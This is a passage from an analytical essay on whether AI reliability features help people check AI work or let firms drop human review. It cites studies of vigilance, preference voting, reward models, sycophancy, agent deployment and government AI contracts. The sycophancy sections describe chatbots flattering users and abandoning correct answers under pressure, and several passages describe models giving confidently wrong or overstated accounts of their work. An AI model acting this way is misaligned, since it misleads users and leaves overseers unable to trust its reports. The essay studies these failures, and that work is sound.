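Good presentation can make that judgment harder. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written research proposals with papers human researchers published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which found that the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A reviewer who judges proposals by how well they read could easily approve a weak one.

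### Fewer mistakes and less watchful reviewers

Higher accuracy may do even more than these properties to remove people, since it certainly reduces how often someone needs to step in. Liang points out that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 36.6% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch at 80% or more, a person has to check in every 22 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, every 223 steps is enough. Liang stresses that human effort still grows in proportion to the length of the task, but an employer would probably care more about needing a tenth as many checks.

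The remaining checks may also become less effective as errors become rarer. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which people looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Reliable automation can have a similar effect on people who have other work to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people did two manual tasks in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They caught failures well when monitoring the system was their only task. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation instead of checking for oneself, may also explain why participants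 in the fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues made less effort when the AI was confident.

Still, less watchful reviewers don't necessarily let more mistakes through. At the rates Wolfe and colleagues found, people would miss 35 tools in 1,000 images when half the images contained one, but only 3 when 1% did. Similarly, if an AI system's accuracy rises from 95% to 97%, its mistakes per 1,000 answers fall from 50 to 30. Reviewers who caught 70% of the 50 mistakes would have let 15 through. They would let more through now only if they caught fewer than half of the 30.

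The greater danger is that a firm relies on a check that is no longer very effective. If a mistake could kill a patient, missing 30% of mistakes is a serious failure even when they are rare. A manager may also notice that a reviewer reads 1,000 answers to find seven mistakes and decide that the job isn't worth paying for. High accuracy can lead a firm to end oversight even though no one has shown that the remaining mistakes are harmless.

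### Where the saved time goes

Defenders of selective automation reply that it lets people spend their limited time where it does the most good. The Utah Department of Commerce argues that automating routine renewals lets clinicians focus on complex, higher-risk patients. Fadul told KSL that dermatologists busy with basic acne cases could spend more time on melanoma, a potentially fatal skin cancer.

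This reply is strong when people are better than the AI at the cases it sends them. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, people were better at the sentences the AI sent them, and leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy. Flags might also keep reviewers alert. About 15% of all System B's answers are wrong, but 65% of its flagged answers are, so a reviewer who sees only flagged answers will find mistakes often.

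But a firm doesn't have to spend the time it saves on harder cases. If it needs 200 checks instead of 1,000, it could have the same staff cover five times as many answers or lay off four-fifths of its reviewers. Nolla's monthly reports to the state cover matters such as patient numbers and outcomes, according to KSL, so they probably won't show whether any dermatologist spent more time on melanoma. Reviewers who see only hard cases are also unlikely to notice when the AI starts getting routine ones wrong.

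A developer therefore can't count on these properties to keep people involved. Confidence and abstention make it easier to stop reviewing most of the work, though they can also make some review practical where checking everything isn't. Citations and legible reasoning favor human review most when software can't check the work. All four also have convincing imitations, some harder to detect than others.

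| Property | Does it help a person judge? | Does it help unattended use? | Can a system imitate it without substance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative confidence | Yes, if it ranks right answers above wrong ones and the person can improve on the doubtful ones | Yes, by showing which answers to let through | Yes, with precise percentages that carry no information, but a record of past answers exposes this |
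| Honest abstention | Partly: it removes likely mistakes but doesn't help find the rest | Yes, if the system has a safe fallback | Yes, by declining questions it could answer, but making it guess can expose this |
| Checkable citations | Yes, if the person opens the source and can find the passage quickly | Only if software checks them | Yes, with real, relevant pages that don't support the claim, and someone has to read the page to find out |
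| Legible reasoning | Yes, if the person can verify the steps | Only if software checks it | Yes, with a coherent case for a wrong answer, which can fool even a careful reader |

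## What people reward when they compare AI answers

Developers have more reason to make AI easy to check if customers want to check it. Much of the evidence about what people want comes from side-by-side votes, in which a person reads two AI answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers also train their systems on such votes, so the systems tend to give the kinds of answers voters like.

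### From votes to training

The developer first uses the votes to train a reward model, as Leng, Huang and colleagues describe in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024). This is usually a language model altered to give each answer a single score instead of writing text. If two answers have scores R₁ and R₂, the reward model predicts that a person will choose the first with probability

1/(1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)).

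The reward model predicts a 50% chance that people will choose an answer when both answers have equal scores, 73% when it leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices as closely as possible. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the chatbot more likely to write the kind that scores high.

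The reward model learns which answer voters preferred, but not why. Suppose one answer tells a bookkeeper that the client can deduct $1,500, and another adds that this is probably right, but only if the client is self-employed. If voters prefer the first because it is more decisive, the reward model may give lower scores to answers with caveats on every subject, including caveats that would have prevented a mistake.

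Votes are only one influence on how a chatbot behaves. Developers also train chatbots on problems with known answers and track their scores on benchmarks, many of which reward guessing.

### More citations or better ones

Search Arena was a public website where people put their own questions to two anonymous AI systems with web search and voted for the better answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes over seven weeks. They fitted the formula above to the votes and added differences between the two answers, such as length, to see which were associated with winning. Longer answers won more often (a coefficient of 0.33), and so did answers with more citations (0.21).

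To find out whether the quality of the citations mattered, the researchers had a language model check each claim in about 800 of the conversations against the page it cited. People favored answers with more citations about equally whether the citations supported the claims (a coefficient of 0.29) or were irrelevant (0.27). On the study's scale, a one-unit advantage in either would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57%. Citations that contradicted the claims had no significant effect, though there may have been too few of them to detect one.

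These are correlations, and answers with many citations may also have been better researched. When the researchers hid the citations and compared a model with web search against the same model without it, users had no overall preference but favored the search version on factual questions. Voters can evidently notice some of what a search adds besides citations, though they don't seem to notice whether a particular link supports a claim.

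*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) found a different result among researchers who judged answers to scientific questions. It analyzed two existing collections, SciArena, which has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA, which has 169 by 31 PhD-level annotators. The table shows the percentage-point change in an answer's chance of winning for a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature relative to the other answer.

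| | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More varied sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More mismatches between the text and the reference list | Not measured | −10.1 |
| Longer answer | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |

The researchers preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources but cited them fewer times. They also marked down answers whose numbered citations didn't match the reference list, a mismatch that a careful reader can notice without opening the sources. The ResearchQA figures are less certain, because every comparison was between the same two models and some of the effects may reflect a preference for one of them.

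Part of the disagreement with Search Arena probably comes from the voters. Researchers read citations as part of their job and may see a long string of them as padding. Only about a fifth of Search Arena's questions were simple factual lookups, and many of its users wanted recommendations or general analysis. The tasks also differed. In SciArena, both models worked from the same set of papers, so extra citations added little, whereas a Search Arena model that cited more had often searched more widely.

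The two studies also analyzed citations differently. Hou and colleagues held the variety of sources constant when they measured the effect of citation count, so a higher count in their analysis largely means citing the same sources repeatedly. Search Arena's users may have liked long citation lists partly for their variety. Hou and colleagues also didn't measure whether the sources supported the claims, so their study can't show that experts notice irrelevant links any better than the public does.

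Developers often save money by having language models vote in place of people. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four such judges, which couldn't open the sources. The judges penalized mismatched references less strongly than the researchers had. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered the judges' preference for an answer by 6 to 20 points. Attaching the links to the wrong titles lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, although those links would have taken a reader to the wrong paper.

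### Expressions of doubt lose votes

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four sets of preference data for signs that raters dislike doubt. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 3.0% compared with 2.7%. Raters therefore preferred plain statements to both expressions of doubt and emphatic certainty.

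A plain statement already sounds confident. In a separate experiment by the same team, people relied on answers that began "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on emphatic ones. Training a chatbot on votes therefore discourages words like "probably" but does little to encourage words like "definitely". This may be why the open models that Sadi and colleagues tested rarely hedged a wrong answer and almost never used emphatic words.

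The gaps in the voting data are small, and some hedged answers may have lost because they were worse. But a reward model can turn a slight dislike into a strong one. Zhou and colleagues gave a reward model trained on this data only the opening words of answers. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average and hedged ones −1.86. By the formula above, a gap that large means people would choose the plain opening more than 99% of the time, although raters had chosen hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. (Sentence fragments are unlike the full answers the model learned from, so the scores may exaggerate its bias.)

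Newer reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top model in a public ranking. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of the right answer and left the wrong answer unhedged. The reward models' accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong and only one was hedged, all five preferred the unhedged one, which is more dangerous for a reader.

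The team reduced this bias without retraining the models. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers and calculates the score from that list. Fein and colleagues fed in pairs of answers that were identical except for the hedge, averaged the lists for each version, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction, p, in which hedging moves the numbers. For any new answer with the list h, they calculated

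h − (p·h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies in that direction, and scored what was left. If hedging changed only the first number in the list, this would set that number to zero and leave the others alone, so a hedged answer and a plain one would get the same score.

The results were less clear-cut in real models, but the bias shrank in all five. After the correction, the models tended to prefer plain answers on questions they could already judge correctly and to prefer hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

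The method's results were less consistent for stated confidence. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred ("low", "medium" or "high") and whether it could identify the right answer. The full correction raised that correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where a half-strength correction did no harm. They didn't train a chatbot with the corrected scores for hedging, so users might see less improvement than was measured in the reward models.

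Leng and colleagues had earlier found that reward models favor a high confidence score even when it is random and the answer is bad. One of their remedies is to score the answer without its stated confidence and then add

2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

where r is that score, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer one point above average gains 0.8 points by stating 90% and loses 0.8 by stating 10%. For an answer one point below average, the bonus and penalty swap. In two small open models, this improved both calibration and discrimination compared with ordinary training on votes. Unlike the Brier penalty in RLCR, it needs no answer key, but it works only to the extent that the answers people like are also the right ones.

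Raters seem to like refusals even less than hedges. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalyzed the scores from 1 to 100 that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 answers in late 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, a one-standard-deviation increase in refusals and disclaimers was associated with a score about 2 points lower, while the same increase in length was associated with a score 5.6 points higher. Phrases urging caution made almost no difference. The refusal measure counts phrases, so it combines honest abstention with safety refusals and stock disclaimers, though people may well dislike being lectured more than being told "I don't know".

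### Telling users what they want to hear

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. It matters for oversight because a chatbot that gives up a correct answer when the user objects can't reliably catch the user's mistakes.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read an AI's verdict on a quarrel in which most human judges thought the narrator was in the wrong. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both, people who got the sycophantic version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends.

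The participants described the sycophantic AI as objective and fair about as often as the other chatbot, so they weren't knowingly choosing flattery over honesty. But the researchers had told the other chatbot to treat the user's behavior as unjustified, and participants may simply have disliked being condemned.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, made a fairer comparison by having 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabeled chatbots, of which one was sycophantic, one was neutral and one challenged them. The sycophantic chatbot was the one that 54.6% most wanted to continue with. People who picked it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two, and those who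 picked the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave objective advice, so some people evidently want candor even in personal conversations.

But more flattery doesn't necessarily win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested how well GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, kept to the truth under different instructions when a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions with one version and rated it out of 5. The table leaves out a mildly sycophantic version.

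| | Accuracy under pressure | What the ratings showed |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | Satisfaction 3.76, trust 3.73 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | Satisfaction 4.41, trust 4.26 |
| Told to be strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |

The ordinary model already sided with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three tests. Making it far more sycophantic destroyed its accuracy under pressure and did not make people like it more. A developer could therefore remove the worst sycophancy with little loss of approval, but going as far as the accurate version might lower approval somewhat.

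That last step may be avoidable. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked its tone rather than its accuracy. The participants also rated it on matters of opinion, while the accuracy scores came from factual questions they never saw. In a second study, 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between the agreeable versions and the others.

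Sycophancy is also harder to remove from a reward model than a bias against hedging. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a single direction didn't solve this, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

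### What a vote leaves out

A voter judges a single exchange, probably without opening the sources, and faces no consequences if the winning answer is wrong. Nobody changes the vote if the error is discovered later. Votes are therefore better evidence of what people like to read than of what they would want from an assistant at work.

People describe their own preferences differently. In the data that Chen and colleagues analyzed, participants rated the importance of factual, informative answers at 89 out of 100 on average, about the same as helpfulness and above every other quality listed. These ratings seem sincere, since participants who gave a quality such as factuality higher priority tended to favor models that others saw as strong in that quality. But people also perceived longer answers as more factual, so they can reward length even when they are sincerely voting for accuracy.

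People's choices also depend on what they are asked to consider. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) describes a comparison of ordinary and retrained models' answers to personal questions. People preferred the ordinary models when asked for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained models more often, though not significantly more than half the time.

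Zhou and colleagues ran a game that provides the best evidence on what happens when mistakes have consequences. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw a hard geography question and an AI's answer, then chose to rely on it or look the answer up later. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored zero. Participants learned the result after each round. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so a player would score zero by relying on all of them and 25 by relying only on the right ones. The wording of the answers was the only practical guide to which were right.

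When the AI hedged all its wrong answers and none of its right ones, players learned to use the hedges almost perfectly. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. Hedging phrases lose votes in preference data, but they helped these players gain up to 25 points.

Other players met an AI whose hedging was wrong in five of the first 20 rounds and correct after that. In the later rounds, people made the right choice 98% of the time if the early errors were needless hedges on right answers, but only 86% if they were confident wrong answers. False confidence therefore harmed later choices more than excessive doubt did, whereas people voting on answers penalize doubt more. Each version had only 25 participants, though, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth, so real users might learn less well.

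The game measured whether people relied on the answers, but not which AI they would choose. People can perform better with a system and still not prefer it, even after using it for real work. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024) reports that people annotating videos did better with an AI's help, but after trying both methods, they preferred working by hand in several respects.

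Repeated use on its own doesn't seem to stop people from preferring sycophantic chatbots. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues asked those assigned a chatbot to discuss personal problems with it 12 times. Ratings of helpfulness stayed higher for the sycophantic version throughout, and its users felt increasingly understood. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). But few people would trace a change that small to a chatbot, and participants never learned from the study whether the chatbot's advice had been good.

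Zhou's players saw the consequences of errors but never chose between assistants, and the people who chose a sycophantic chatbot did so without seeing the consequences of its advice. A more direct test would have bookkeepers use two assistants on real accounts, tell them which answers were wrong, and then ask which assistant they would pay to keep.

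## What businesses and public bodies ask for and buy

Businesses and public bodies choose between AI systems whenever they renew a contract or switch models. They use a system for months and have to deal with its mistakes, so their purchases should be better evidence of what people want from an assistant than votes on single answers are. But they most often ask for AI to be "more reliable", which can mean several things.

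### Three meanings of "more reliable"

Suppose an accounting firm gets 1,000 answers a month from a chatbot, 100 of them wrong, and a bookkeeper spends six minutes checking every answer. If the firm asks the vendor for more reliability, it may want fewer errors, errors that are easier to catch, or a chatbot that nobody has to check. The table shows what each might look like.

| What the vendor delivers | Wrong answers a month | Hours of checking |
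|---|---|---|
| The same chatbot | 100 | 100 |
| Half as many errors | 50 | 100 |
| Sources and calculations that take two minutes to check | 100 | 33 |
| So few errors that the firm stops checking | 5 | 0 |

If the AI makes half as many errors, the bookkeeper has fewer to correct. Checking still takes just as long unless the firm decides that it can check fewer answers.

A firm's stated wishes rarely show whether it wants reliability that helps people oversee AI or reliability that lets AI work alone. A better test would be to offer the firm two chatbots at the same price, one more accurate and the other quicker to check, and see which it keeps after six months. Another clue is whether the firm measures how long its reviewers take. The best evidence is probably what happens to the reviewers when errors fall, because a firm that wanted to stop checking will move them to other work or lay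 them off.

### What 80,508 users complained about

Complaints are much easier to collect than evidence of this kind. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users during one week in December 2025. Unreliability was the most common concern, raised by 26.7%, compared with 22.3% for jobs and the economy.

The category combines hallucinations, inaccuracy, fake citations and the burden of checking. Someone who complains about that burden might be happy with links to the right paragraph, but might be just as happy with a model that made so few mistakes that checking seemed pointless. One American user objected to paying a permanent "fact-check tax" on an assistant that sounds sure but is often wrong. Informative confidence would reduce that tax by showing which answers to check, and higher accuracy might reduce it too. (Anthropic presents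 this quotation under misinformation, so the unreliability category may not even include all the complaints about checking.)

Other interview results also don't show whether users would rather have fewer mistakes or quicker checks. About 37% of users said unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, while 22% said AI helps them decide. Nearly half the lawyers had experienced unreliability firsthand, yet lawyers were also the most likely to report better decisions, so they evidently find AI worth using despite its mistakes.

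Users seem to disagree about the third meaning. The largest group, 18.8%, most wanted AI to take over routine work so that they could concentrate on harder problems. But 21.9% worried about losing human autonomy, a category that includes AI making decisions without oversight. Everyone in the sample already used Claude, and Claude both asked the questions and sorted the answers. More importantly, the interviewer asked about hopes and fears in general, so nobody had to choose between a more accurate assistant and one that was easier to check.

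### How companies use agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and analyzed survey responses about 86 agents in use or on trial. When they asked why organizations had built the agents, 80% of those who answered chose higher productivity, 72% chose fewer hours of human work, and only 12% chose reducing risk.

Most of these agents nevertheless worked under close supervision. About 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% of respondents relied on people to judge whether the outputs were right. Only 31 people answered the question about judging outputs, so the true share could plausibly be between 57% and 86%. At one company, an agent recommended fixes for software failures and engineers carried them out. At another, the agent could write bug reports but couldn't change the live system.

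The interviews suggest that companies oversee agents for practical reasons rather than because they value oversight for its own sake. Teams limited their agents because the agents were unpredictable, and they relied on people because few of their tasks could be tested automatically. Reliability was the biggest obstacle to development. Pan and colleagues define it as the chance of operating without failure, which is closer to making fewer errors than to making errors that are easy to catch. A company that supervises an agent for these reasons might stop when the agent improves. The researchers think human review could last as a deliberate design principle, though companies would have to weigh it against their wish to reduce hours of human work.

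Teams chose models by comparing how well the most powerful ones they could get performed on their own tasks. The cost of running a model mattered little next to the salaries of the doctors or engineers it assisted. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no formal set of test questions with expected answers. Without a record of which answers were right, a team can't measure calibration or discrimination.

Some teams wanted a confidence signal enough to build their own. In at least two of the companies, a second model rated its confidence in each response. The system sent experts the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones, which makes it a form of selective automation. One of these systems helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval. The team may discover its mistakes only when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money, so they can't quickly learn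 whether the confidence scores are reliable.

Some teams kept old models running alongside better new ones because an upgrade could break instructions and tests written around the old model's behavior. These teams evidently valued consistent behavior more than a few points of accuracy.

The study ran from April to November 2025, before today's strongest models came out. Many participants came from the researchers' networks and from events for people who build agents, so the percentages may not hold for companies in general. The survey is better evidence of how teams coped with unreliable agents than of what they would pay for now.

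### What the vendors advertise

The coding company Cognition both sells AI models and buys access to other companies' models. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens by reporting that the new model scored 50.0% on a coding benchmark, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1, and was 64% cheaper. None of the four benchmark scores in the main results table measures how well the model's confidence separates good code from bad.

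One launch can't represent the whole industry, but success rates have an obvious appeal because buyers can compare them quickly. Abstention now affects a model's standing on AA-Omniscience, so vendors have some reason to advertise that too. Confidence estimates are harder for buyers to get, because vendors don't always give customers their models' internal probabilities.

The benchmark in Cognition's headline was its own. It grew out of a complaint, shared by many buyers of coding tools, that models were writing code that passed tests but that nobody wanted to keep. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, wrote tasks based on their own projects. Each spent over 40 hours per task and set out what would make them accept or reject a change. Code that fails any requirement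 marked as a "blocker" scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total of the requirements the code meets, including those for style and readability.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, it sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text, but if a developer later changed where the function sent its output, the two parts of the warning would end up in different places. The solution failed because the maintainer had made this a blocker.

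Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than the previous version. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, or meeting requirements the request doesn't state. If a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a similar part, a thorough agent fixes both. The table shows how four models scored on both versions.

| | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
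|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

When Cognition launched SWE-2 in September, it advertised the model as coming within a few points of GPT-6 Astra at a quarter of the cost. On the new version, the gap is 19 points. SWE-2 might still be a good buy for a customer with small, clearly described jobs, but a customer with large, vague jobs would have learned little from the advertised comparison.

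FrontierCode rewards several things that help a reviewer, including readable code and changes that touch only the necessary files. The agent's tests must also fail on the original, broken program, which shows that they detect the problem. But the benchmark aims to measure how well a model would do as an independent contributor, and Cognition explains that users increasingly want models to work autonomously. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the agent in the earlier version as working alone in a sealed environment. The published criteria don't include the time a reviewer needs or whether the agent warned of a weakness. An agent that missed the second bug would presumably get the same zero whether it admitted that it hadn't looked or claimed to have fixed everything. Buyers' needs shaped this test, mainly their wish for code they can accept without corrections.

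Cognition's choice of models suggests that it also cares about candor. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, says its engineers try each new model on a day of real work because "we trust no eval". When earlier models investigated a software failure, they confidently reported the first plausible cause and stopped, and the engineers learned to ignore them. Claude Fable 5 found the root cause and said what it didn't know, and Alberti says this rebuilt trust.

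But Alberti was most impressed by how long the model could work unattended. He told it to keep going until he woke up, and it made real progress for eight hours. Cognition evidently trusts the same agent to admit what it doesn't know and to work alone overnight. Similarly, in a second customer story from Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* series, the coding company Cursor treats a right answer as the minimum and scores models on whether they understood what the user wanted. Anthropic published both stories to sell its models, so they are better evidence of what it thinks buyers want to hear than of how a typical buyer chooses.

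### Courts and government contracts

Buyers are likely to care most about being able to check an AI's work when they can be punished for mistakes they miss. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 because the lawyers had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, then stood by those decisions when the court questioned them. The judge accepted that lawyers may use AI but held them responsible for the accuracy of what they file. This gives lawyers a strong reason to want AI tools that link to real decisions. The AI's developer was not fined, however, so it would be affected only if lawyers switched to a different product.

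US federal agencies have gone further and written one of the properties into their contracts. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), says that language models agencies buy must be truthful and must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The memo implements an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". Agencies should make the relevant terms material to payment, so a vendor that refuses to correct a violation could lose the contract. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) sent the principles to its contracting staff in an acquisition letter in May.

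The memo requires every agency to ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model's training and known risks. Agencies may also ask about features that make a model cite its sources if they think they need to, but the memo doesn't require it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed requiring much more in an early draft. Under *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), AI systems that reason or search would have had to summarize their intermediate steps and link directly to their sources, with the relevant excerpts. Those excerpts are close to what helped people catch mistakes in the experiments with passages. However, officials would have seen only a summary of the reasoning, and a summary can leave out whatever swayed the answer.

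GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and a formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and must have it acknowledge uncertainty. They must also tell the government within seven days about a change that makes outputs materially less truthful. Will doesn't mention the draft's requirements for links and excerpts, so it's unclear whether GSA kept them.

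The wording on uncertainty covers only cases where the available evidence is incomplete or contradictory, but a model can also be wrong about something every source agrees on. A chatbot that told an official the wrong deduction limit with complete confidence wouldn't clearly break this part of the clause, because the tax code isn't in doubt. The wording also doesn't require hedges to fall mostly on wrong answers, so a vendor could comply by hedging more often, even if its hedges were as uninformative as those Sadi and colleagues measured.

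A critique in Lawfare argues that OMB doesn't explain how a language model is supposed to determine whether something is true, and that models have no mechanism for doing so. The first criticism is fair, but the second goes too far, because models' internal probabilities often carry some information about whether their answers are right. The government keeps the right to run its own automated tests of truthfulness, so an agency could test whether a model expresses uncertainty when it is more likely to be wrong, though the clause doesn't require this.

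The European Union's AI Act regulates oversight more directly, for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret their output. Under Article 14, developers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on them too much, and override or stop them. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring. The two articles have therefore had little time to influence what companies buy.

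Utah's rules for AI prescribers mostly ask for a success rate instead, in the form of agreement with physicians.

### Why buyers may undervalue easier checking

Calibration takes a customer a long time to judge, whereas a success rate on a benchmark can be read straight from the vendor's results. Suppose a vendor claims that its chatbot's "90% confident" answers are right 90% of the time, but the true figure is 80%. A customer who checks 20 of them would expect four mistakes instead of two. But a chatbot that was right 90% of the time would make four or more mistakes in about 13% of such samples, and one that was right 80% of the time would make three or fewer in about 41%. The customer would need to check roughly 70 answers to have a good chance of telling the two apart, and the same number again for every other confidence level.

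The person who signs the contract often doesn't do the checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task alone, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI without checking. The worker picks the option that is best for them, weighing success against effort. The employer judges the outcome without seeing how the worker produced it.

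If a worker hands over a task, the chance of a right result is

a + (1 − a)φc,

where a is the AI's accuracy, c is the worker's, and φ is the chance that the worker notices an error. In one of the versions they study, φ = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where s is the effort put into checking and α is how good the worker is at it. When workers notice an error, they redo the task themselves.

The table works through an example with the paper's illustrative numbers. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 points from a right result and loses 6 from a wrong one, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. The worker also loses 2 points for the effort of doing the task, but the employer counts that effort at only 30% of its value to the worker.

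| | Works alone | Poor checker with AI (α = 0.1) | Good checker with AI (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on checking | None | 0 | 0.72 |
| Chance of a right result | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Worker's payoff | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Employer's payoff | 6.9 | 4.9 | 8.6 |

The poor checker hands the task over and doesn't check the result, because checking would take more effort than it is worth to them. This leaves them better off than when they worked alone, but it leaves the employer worse off. They aren't being careless or misplacing their trust, and they would do the task themselves if they had as much riding on the result as the employer does.

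In this example, a tool that made the poor checker five times better at checking would raise the employer's payoff from 4.9 to 7.5, because the worker would then find checking worthwhile. A more accurate AI could have the opposite effect. Suppose another poor checker works faster, so that doing the task lowers their own payoff by only 1 point. If the AI is right 65% of the time, they still do the work themselves and the employer gets 7.2. If the AI improves to 70%, they hand the work over without checking it, and the employer's payoff falls to 6.2. The employer does better than at 65% only once the AI reaches about 74%. Huang and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that a better AI can lower the value an institution gets from some of its workers.

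The model suggests how a buyer could go wrong, although it isn't about purchasing. If an employer counts only 30% of a bookkeeper's effort, a feature that saves 1 point of that effort is worth 0.3 points to the employer, unless it also prevents mistakes. Preventing mistakes would be worth much more, but a manager who doesn't know whether anyone checks the AI's answers can't tell that easier checking would prevent them, and may well blame the AI and ask for a more accurate one. The numbers are only illustrative, and an employer that pays its reviewers by the hour would count their time more fully.

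### Whether liability and repeat business correct this

Customers who are liable for mistakes have a good reason to pay for output they can check. The lawyers in New York paid a fine, Air Canada had to pay damages, and a federal contractor that ignores the terms on truthfulness could lose its contract. Pan and colleagues found that companies kept especially tight control over agents that deal with customers, for example by requiring a person to approve critical steps. Somebody at those companies has to read what the agent proposes, so the companies would gain if it were quicker to read.

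But liability also rewards making fewer mistakes. A lawyer who fears a fine could buy a tool that links every citation to the decision it cites, or could switch to one of the newest models, which rarely invent citations. Switching to a newer model protects against fines for invented cases, but it doesn't protect a client if the model misreports a real one. Liability can also lead a company to have a person sign every output without giving them time to read it. The company then has someone to blame, and the model's developer has no more reason to make the output legible.

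Repeat business may encourage candor better than liability does when customers learn about mistakes quickly. Cognition's engineers stopped listening to models that guessed confidently, and the players in Zhou's game learned which answers to trust. In both cases, people soon found out when a claim was false. Vendors of coding tools should therefore have some incentive to make their models candid, even if their launch announcements are mostly about benchmark scores. The incentive is weaker in accounting, where a firm could renew its contract twice before the tax office finds the first wrong deduction.
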